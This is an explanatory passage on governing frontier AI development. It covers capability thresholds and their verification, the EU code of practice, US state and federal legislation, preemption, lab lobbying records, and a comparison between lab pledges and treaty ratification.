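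### Can anyone verify a capability threshold?

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually appear the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is useful because researchers can calculate it without deciding which human skills count as intelligence.

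Perplexity is much less useful for comparing labs. The score depends on the text that researchers choose and on how each model divides that text into pieces. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI also calculates its published figures from internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Its essay does not specify a first limit, a body to verify compliance, or a penalty.

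An independent evaluator could fix some of this by running every lab's model on the same secret text, adjusting for how each model divides words, and adding tests of reasoning and practical tasks. Someone would still have to judge what score is too dangerous. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputes over such judgements at present, but he would rather have the government make these decisions than the companies. His group prefers to cap the computing power labs use for AI research, which evaluators could at least try to count.

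Waiting periods also look easier to verify, since an evaluator with access to a lab's records could check whether researchers had used a new model too early. A lab could still avoid the wait by describing a major advance as a minor update. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any pacing commitment, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Mowshowitz says labs have so far given their evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without the research records, an evaluator could still test a finished model, but would struggle to tell a rival whether the lab had slowed down.

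## What do legislatures and regulators add, and what do they block?

Legislatures can impose duties that a lab's rivals could not persuade it to accept. A law that codifies a pledge binds the developers that refused to sign it as well as those that did. Lawmakers can also influence a pledge before anyone writes it, because a company that expects a strict law may sign something milder in the hope of avoiding it. If a bill fails, however, nobody can require labs to do more than they pledged, though individual labs may still choose to.

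The threat of a law makes reluctant labs readier to sign a pledge and gives strict ones a reason to refuse. In the three-lab example, Lab C's founder, whose ideal standard is 25, refuses anything above 30 when the alternative is to stay at 20. If the founder expects a law to set the standard at 45 unless the labs agree among themselves, a pledge of 40 becomes attractive because it is closer to 25 than the law would be. Lab A's chief executive, who wants 70, would rather wait for the law. The threat has neither effect if nobody believes the law will pass.

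### Europe's code of practice

In Europe the law came first. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

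The EU AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns those duties into specific measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't must still show compliance in some other adequate way.

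The code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments, and each developer still decides which risks are acceptable. But the code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

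More than two dozen companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta did not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI criticised the copyright rules and signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies must find their own ways to show compliance on transparency and copyright, and Meta must also do so on safety and security. The Commission warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information, and promised signatories some patience in the first year if they were making an honest effort.

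During that first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

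Enforcement also changes what a company gains by leaving. A lab that abandoned the Seoul commitments would have no further obligations under them, whereas a lab that left the European code would have the same legal duties as before, find it harder to prove that it met them, and probably face more questions from the AI Office. Its main way to avoid those duties would be to keep a model off the European market, which would lose it customers. The European Union has made testing compulsory, but the code does not limit how fast a lab may advance, which is the kind of promise labs find hardest to make.

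### What the American states turned into law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that went further than any pledge of the time. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost and so could miss a smaller model put to a dangerous use. For the next year, California relied mainly on the labs' own promises to manage catastrophic risk.

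Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Duty | Voluntary pledges | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
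|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one (Seoul) | Write one and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Models that are too dangerous | Hold them back if risks exceed the lab's own thresholds (Seoul) | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban | The 2025 bill had a ban; the amendments removed it |
| Outside audit | Consider outside evaluation (Seoul); hire an auditor (2026 accord) | Every year from 2026 | A draft required one every year from 2030; legislators removed it | An early draft required one; legislators removed it |
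| Incident reports | Work toward sharing information on risks (2023) | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; the 2025 bill had $10 million and $30 million |

Legislators kept labs' duties to publish and report but dropped the potentially far more expensive duties to hold back a model or admit an auditor. They also reduced the penalties. For a first serious violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

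SB 53 is stronger than the table suggests in one respect. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Secretly breaking a framework is therefore much riskier under SB 53 than publicly weakening it. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

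Illinois has since adopted the audit requirement that California and New York removed. SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The signatories of the voluntary White House accord have promised to hire their auditors a year before that. The Illinois requirement will be more useful if a signatory loses interest in the accord, or if a large developer never signed it.

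Five legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois do not think those laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on every frontier lab to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that they did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation.

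Legislators rarely ask an industry to do something voluntarily just after regulating it. One reason these sponsors did is that none of their three laws limits the pace of development. Legislators can require audits fairly easily, but if they ordered labs to slow down, they would worry about losing them to other states or countries. In their statement, the sponsors also give the labs no antitrust protection for the agreement they ask them to negotiate.

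### How one senator stopped a federal bill

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory safety bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate and votes, and fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

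Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state laws.

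An objection of this kind blocks only the faster route, so Warner could still have taken his bill through committee. But Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, so Warner would probably have faced the same opponent there. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised on 1 October to continue and expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November. The bill had not become law by 4 December. Like the defence bill, it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

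Two weeks before Warner's attempt, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, also sought unanimous consent for a bill and failed. His bill would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that such an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy refused because it could cause more delay. Since any one of a hundred senators can block a bill under unanimous consent, the procedure will rarely produce a law that places a heavy burden on anyone.

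With Warner's bill blocked, the labs had only voluntary arrangements. In June, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before they went to trusted partners, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Labs can legally refuse. The September accord acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time, but the House speaker, Mike Johnson, responded by praising the companies' principles and promising no legislation. Politicians who oppose a law can cite a pledge as a reason not to pass one. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for record stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price.

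### The other veto points in Congress

Cruz had been working on his own bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it within a week. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the terms under discussion. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. Federal courts might have a role if the government wanted to block a model, and states would lose the power to enforce some of their rules.

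By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so his committee could not take up the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The negotiators had discussed at length what "reasonable" steps might be, but seemed further apart on who would enforce them and what would happen to state law.

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would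 let a public official enforce a lab's promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft so broad that up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its drafters split most of it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none had reached the full House. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, and called the process "frustratingly slow".

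| Veto point | Who holds it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | The chair and a majority of members | Energy and Commerce had not held the hearing Obernolte wanted by mid-September |
| House floor | The speaker, who largely controls the schedule | Johnson promised no legislation |
| Senate committee | The chair and a majority of members | Cruz postponed action until after the election |
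| Unanimous consent | Any senator | Paul stopped Kennedy's bill; Cruz stopped Warner's |
| Filibuster | 41 senators, who can prevent a vote on most bills | No AI safety bill got this far |
| The other chamber | A majority of its members | No AI safety bill got this far |
| President | Trump, unless two-thirds of both chambers override him | He suggested on 14 September that he would not sign new AI rules |

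The elections have changed who holds some of these vetoes without removing them. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will choose the speaker and the committee chairs, so Cruz will lose his power over the Commerce Committee's agenda, though he can still object to unanimous consent. If all Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans if every member votes.

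Trump's position therefore determines how moderate a bill has to be. If he is willing to sign, the sponsors only have to satisfy the fourth most sympathetic Republican in the Senate; otherwise they have to satisfy the eleventh, who will probably want a weaker bill. He has given them little encouragement. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes him promising never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

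Even if committee leaders all want safety rules, they could lose months deciding who gets to write them. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a single select committee on AI so that the subject is not scattered across several committees. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel because it would take work away from them.

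### What officials can do without a new law

The Trump administration opposes new rules, but it has interfered with the release of frontier models more directly than any state has. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the action against Anthropic, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

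An episode like this could make labs more willing to sign commitments the White House asks for, since officials have shown that they can take a product off the market at short notice. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the government was in advanced talks with labs that month about voluntary standards and was considering an independent regulator to vet models. But this kind of power gives a lab little idea of what it must do to comply. Officials can also lift restrictions as quickly as they imposed them, which gives a lab little assurance that its competitors will still be testing their models next year.

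### Who would lose if Congress overrode the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also prohibit states from regulating a subject at all, which makes the federal rule both the minimum and the maximum. Or it can set only a minimum, which replaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in place.

If Congress required an audit every two years and barred states from requiring more, Illinois's annual audits would end and labs would face half as many. If the federal requirement were only a minimum, Illinois could keep its annual audits, and the requirement would also apply in states that have no audit rule. Preemption does not always weaken the rules, though. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June called for audits twice a year, so even if it had barred states from requiring more, it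 would have been stricter than Illinois on audit frequency.

The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The draft had limited this restriction to three years unless Congress renewed it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a Washington conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), replied that definitions that differ between states are expensive for companies, especially small ones.

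Schruers' argument applies better to consumer rules than to frontier safety, because the state frontier laws target the largest developers. A company with billions in revenue can afford to send similar reports to three states. It would have a stronger complaint if two states demanded incompatible safety measures, but California, New York and Illinois have mostly asked for the same documents.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, rather than a maximum. Obernolte has not agreed to it, and she may go ahead without him. The change should make the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House and harder to pass in the Senate, where at least four Republicans would have to give up the uniform national rule that Cruz has asked for. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also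 raises the practical question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state might require fewer audits than Congress but make the results public, and lawyers could argue for years over which rule is more protective.

The president cannot preempt state law on his own, but he can pressure states to change it. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. The state had struggled with that law since adopting it and might have changed it anyway.

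Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Without a federal law, companies that hoped to escape state rules face a growing number of them. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor in June 2026 that companies were growing impatient as the states got ahead (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). The state laws have given large labs a reason to want a federal statute, even one with duties they used to resist.

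### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

A company can safely praise regulation that has no chance of passing. How it responded to specific bills is better evidence of what it would accept, especially when a bill had a clause that would cost it money.

| Company | Stated support | Record on actual laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government power to block dangerous models; no preemption unless the federal law is as strong as its own proposal | Asked for SB 1047 to be narrowed, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; endorsed SB 53; supports the Illinois law |
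| OpenAI | A federal licensing agency (2023); mandatory review of models (2026) | Lobbied to narrow the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; asked for relief from state laws in 2025; supports the Illinois law |
| xAI | Elon Musk backed SB 1047 and the 2026 calls for pacing | Signed one chapter of the European code; sued Colorado |
| Meta | Signed the White House accord | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the European code |

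OpenAI's position on regulation has changed the most. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license powerful models. The next month, TIME revealed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should set the rules, although Congress was nowhere near doing so. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.

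By June 2026, Semafor reported, OpenAI was promoting "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on state laws instead of overriding them. Altman was recommending mandatory review of models to members of both parties. The risks may have persuaded him. The timing is also consistent with OpenAI having failed to stop state regulation and now preferring one strict rule to several.

Anthropic has been more consistent, though in July 2024 it also asked legislators to weaken SB 1047. It wanted to prevent California from penalising a lab before any harm occurred and from creating a new agency to supervise developers. Wiener accepted much of this. Anthropic's later proposals are stricter. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government power to block or deter the release of dangerous models, and for fines linked to worldwide revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more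 than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The five principles that Dario Amodei published in November went further.

Political donations show a similar division. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a rival fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York assembly. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wants, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an audit bill may not care much about the distinction.

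Companies can also let a trade association oppose a bill, without any one member having to defend that position in public. CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Checking what a lab's associations have told legislators about a clause therefore helps show whether the lab supports the duty it would impose.

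Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits. These duties would burden labs the least, and the signatories of the White House accord have already promised most of them, so writing them into law would mainly affect developers that have promised nothing. A power to block a model would meet more resistance, even from companies that have asked for it in general terms, because people would then argue over who uses the power and on what evidence.

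## How does adoption by a lab differ from ratification by a country?

A lab can join a safety pledge on the day its chief executive decides to. A country that signs a treaty usually needs its legislature's approval before the treaty binds it, which can take years and may never come. A change of government does not release a country from a treaty, whereas a lab's next chief executive can often drop a voluntary pledge. But American presidents have withdrawn the country from several treaties without asking the Senate, which had approved them.

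### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A government that signs a treaty usually shows that it supports the text and intends to seek approval at home. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires the government to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. That duty ends if the government makes clear that it will not ratify.

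A country ratifies a treaty by formally accepting its obligations. In Britain, the government must first lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps voting against it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties. In the United States, the Senate votes on whether to consent, and the president can decline to ratify even if it does.

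A treaty enters into force, binding the countries that have ratified it, once it meets the conditions in its text. These usually include a minimum number of ratifications, so the first countries to ratify may wait years before they have any duties under it. A lab is in a similar position if its pledge takes effect only when named rivals make the same pledge.

| Question | A lab and a voluntary pledge | The United States and a treaty |
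|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | The chief executive or another senior officer | The president or someone he authorises |
| Who else must approve? | Often nobody, though the board can overrule the signatory | The Senate |
| What is the voting threshold? | Normally a majority of the directors at a meeting, if the board votes at all | Two-thirds of the senators present |
| How long does it take? | Days to months | Months to decades |
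| Are the reasons public? | Only those the company chooses to publish | Mostly, through hearings, debates and recorded votes |
| Whom does it bind? | The company, though rivals can seldom enforce it | The country; companies usually only through domestic law |
| How does exit work? | Management or the board can usually leave at once | The government gives the notice the treaty requires, often three months to a year |

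A treaty stays before the Senate until senators act on it or the president withdraws it, whereas a bill lapses when a Congress ends. President Truman sent the Genocide Convention to the Senate in 1949, and the Senate consented in 1986. A safety treaty could also wait for more supportive senators, though its technical limits would probably be useless after a wait that long.

### Treaty or executive agreement?

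If all 100 senators attend, 34 of them can block a treaty. Presidents have therefore made more than nine-tenths of American international agreements since the Second World War as executive agreements, which are equally binding under international law. An executive agreement needs no new vote if it is based on an existing statute or treaty, or on the president's own constitutional powers.

A US president can also ask both chambers of Congress to approve an international agreement by passing a law, which requires only ordinary majorities. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, by 234 votes to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate. The Senate vote would have been too low to approve it as a treaty, which would have required two-thirds of the 99 senators voting, or 66.

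The same choice would matter for an AI agreement in the Congress that meets in January 2027. If every Democratic senator were in favor, a treaty would still need 11 Republican votes, while an agreement approved by law in both chambers would need only four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Both routes would need President Trump's cooperation, because Congress can override his veto of a law but cannot make him negotiate or ratify an agreement.

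International agreements based on the U.S. president's powers alone are the quickest to join and the easiest to leave. Of the ways a country can commit itself, they are the most similar to a pledge that a lab's chief executive signs without consulting the board. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. President Trump took the country out in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026.

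### Two treaties the Senate would not accept

On 25 July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that required developed countries to limit their emissions unless developing countries accepted specific commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

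The Byrd-Hagel resolution was not legally binding, and President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998. But Clinton never sent it to the Senate, where it had no realistic chance of approval, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The resolution had publicly set out the terms the Senate would accept before the final negotiations, which left the two sides no room to compromise. The senators demanded new commitments from developing countries, but governments had agreed in 1995 that these talks would not impose any.

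The senators' objection resembles the one that labs make to slowing down alone. They feared that American industry would bear costs that competitors in China and India escaped. The Senate could well reject one-sided limits on AI as it did one-sided limits on emissions, so an American treaty on pacing would probably need Chinese participation from the start.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reached a Senate vote. Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it in committee for two years. Democrats pressed for action, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leadership suddenly offered a vote within days. When the treaty's supporters realised they would lose, they sought a postponement. More than 60 senators were willing to put off the vote, but a few opponents of the treaty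 refused.

On 13 October 1999, the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with Senator Byrd voting "present". Approval required 67 votes, but the treaty did not win even a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not decide the outcome. The committee chairman's power to delay and the short timetable may have mattered more, because they left little time to persuade Republicans who had technical doubts about verification and the reliability of old warheads.

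The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and did not resume them in the two decades after the Senate voted against ratifying the test ban treaty. A government can follow a rule it has refused to ratify, much as a lab can test its models without signing a pledge. But without ratification, other countries have less assurance that the government will keep following the rule.

More than 170 countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, so any one of them can block it. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified.

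### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, set a much lower threshold for its framework convention on AI, which requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention needs only five ratifications, including at least three from member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

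The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was not in force on 4 December 2026. On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified the convention. Even if four more had ratified it the next day, the waiting period would have delayed its entry into force until February 2027.

The European Union signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024 and took about 20 months to ratify it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Member state governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, then had to give final approval (Sud.ua, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). The Council of Europe received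 the ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member countries is listed separately as a signatory, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. San Marino's ratification would count as much as Britain's, so no large country can block the convention by staying out.

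Portfolio suggests several reasons for the delay. Governments may need a vote in parliament, consultations between ministries or new domestic rules. Some may also be wary of the conference of parties, which could not punish anyone but would interpret the text and monitor how countries applied it once the convention was in force. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio describes, calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty as soon as they sign, and can put off the obligations. Labs that signed the White House accord also received public credit when they signed.

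Ratification may also change little for the labs. The convention lets each party choose whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or to address the risks from those companies through other appropriate measures. Norway chose to apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies by enforcing its existing AI Act. A developer that already complied with the Act would probably notice no difference, which may help explain why the European Parliament approved the convention by a large majority.

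### Does a legislature make a promise more credible?

In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), the political scientist Lisa Martin argues that a government is a better partner in international agreements when its legislature takes part in making them, even though a legislature can undo the government's promises. Other countries learn what legislators will support. The executive is less likely to promise something it cannot carry out, and legislators who approved the agreement are more likely to pass the laws and budgets it requires.

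Martin found that EU countries whose parliaments closely supervised ministers tended to put common market rules into national law more reliably. Denmark's parliament, for example, instructs ministers before they negotiate in Brussels. The more reliable countries may also have had more efficient governments, which could explain part of the difference. Martin also found little sign that American presidents used executive agreements mainly to escape a hostile Senate.

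In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that American treaties tended to last longer than executive agreements, even after accounting for differences such as subject matter. This fits Martin's argument, though presidents may choose the harder treaty procedure for agreements they already expect to last.

The main objection to her argument is that the Senate often has no further role once it has consented to a treaty. In 1972 it approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, by 88 votes to 2. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 without another vote, and the treaty ended six months later. President Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, although the Senate had approved it by 93 votes to 5. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a challenge to President Carter's decision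 to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own.

These withdrawals weaken Martin's argument but do not refute it. The missile defence treaty had lasted 30 years, and its text allowed either side to leave. Legislators also have more influence when they pass a domestic law to carry out a treaty, because a president who leaves the treaty cannot repeal the law. If Congress required labs to admit inspectors under an AI treaty, the labs would still have to admit them after an American withdrawal, although the administration might enforce the law less energetically.

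Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal from a treaty. A December 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution lets Congress restrict the president this way. Still, a similar rule for an AI agreement would give other countries more assurance that the United States would stay in than the Senate's consent to joining alone.

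### Could a board committee or trust do the same for a company?

A board committee could give rivals some of the information that Martin thinks legislatures provide, but only if it sometimes refuses to approve a pledge. Suppose a lab's rivals expect it to keep half of the pledges its chief executive wants to sign. The lab's committee approves 90 per cent of the pledges the lab would keep and 30 per cent of those it would break. Out of 100 proposed pledges, it approves 45 that the lab will keep and 15 that it will break, so rivals can expect the lab to keep three-quarters of the pledges it signs. If the committee approved every pledge, rivals would still expect the lab to keep only half.

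A company that gave such a committee or a trust a vote on withdrawal could write the rule into its charter. Delaware law lets a company require more than a simple majority of directors for particular decisions. A charter is a better place for the rule than a board resolution because directors can normally repeal a resolution themselves but cannot amend the charter without a shareholder vote. The shareholder vote would offer little protection in a company whose founder controls most of the votes.

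The committee would have to publish its decision and some of its reasons, because rivals would otherwise struggle to tell whether it had examined a pledge carefully or only briefly. Senators who lost the vote on the test ban explained their position in public, so other governments could judge whether a later attempt might succeed. Dissenting directors, however, usually keep quiet or resign.

Even an open and independent committee would differ from a legislature because the public does not elect it. Voters who dislike a senator's decision on a treaty can support someone else, but people an unsafe model might harm cannot vote for a lab's directors. Anthropic's trust is supposed to consider those people's interests, but the existing trustees choose their successors. A legislature also contains an opposition that gains from exposing a broken promise, an incentive directors seldom have.

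A lab can also change owners after making a commitment. SpaceX, for example, bought xAI less than two years after xAI signed the Seoul commitments. Someone who buys a lab's shares inherits its contracts but can replace the directors and abandon its voluntary pledges. A treaty, by contrast, still binds a country after an election, and other governments can complain if a new president ignores it. Labs that rely on one another's commitments could ask for a contract that survives a sale, or for a clause that releases the others if one lab's new owner withdraws.

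Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country cannot use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty, but a lab must obey domestic law even when that means breaking a shared commitment. If Congress prohibited a joint delay, the labs would have to abandon it even if their boards had approved it. In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, and it did not need the consent of Anthropic's trustees.

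Labs, unlike countries, are also subject to competition law. The Senate could announce in advance that it would accept emission limits only if other countries did too, but a lab that publicly offered to delay its model if a rival did the same might be accused of inviting the rival to collude. The Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, after the company's chief executive used a 2004 earnings call to describe the terms on which it would stop competing on price. Valassis settled in 2006. A safety committee could reduce this risk by publishing conditions that depend on an independent test or a new law instead of a competitor's plans.

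### How far governments had gone by December 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks but have not made a treaty. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

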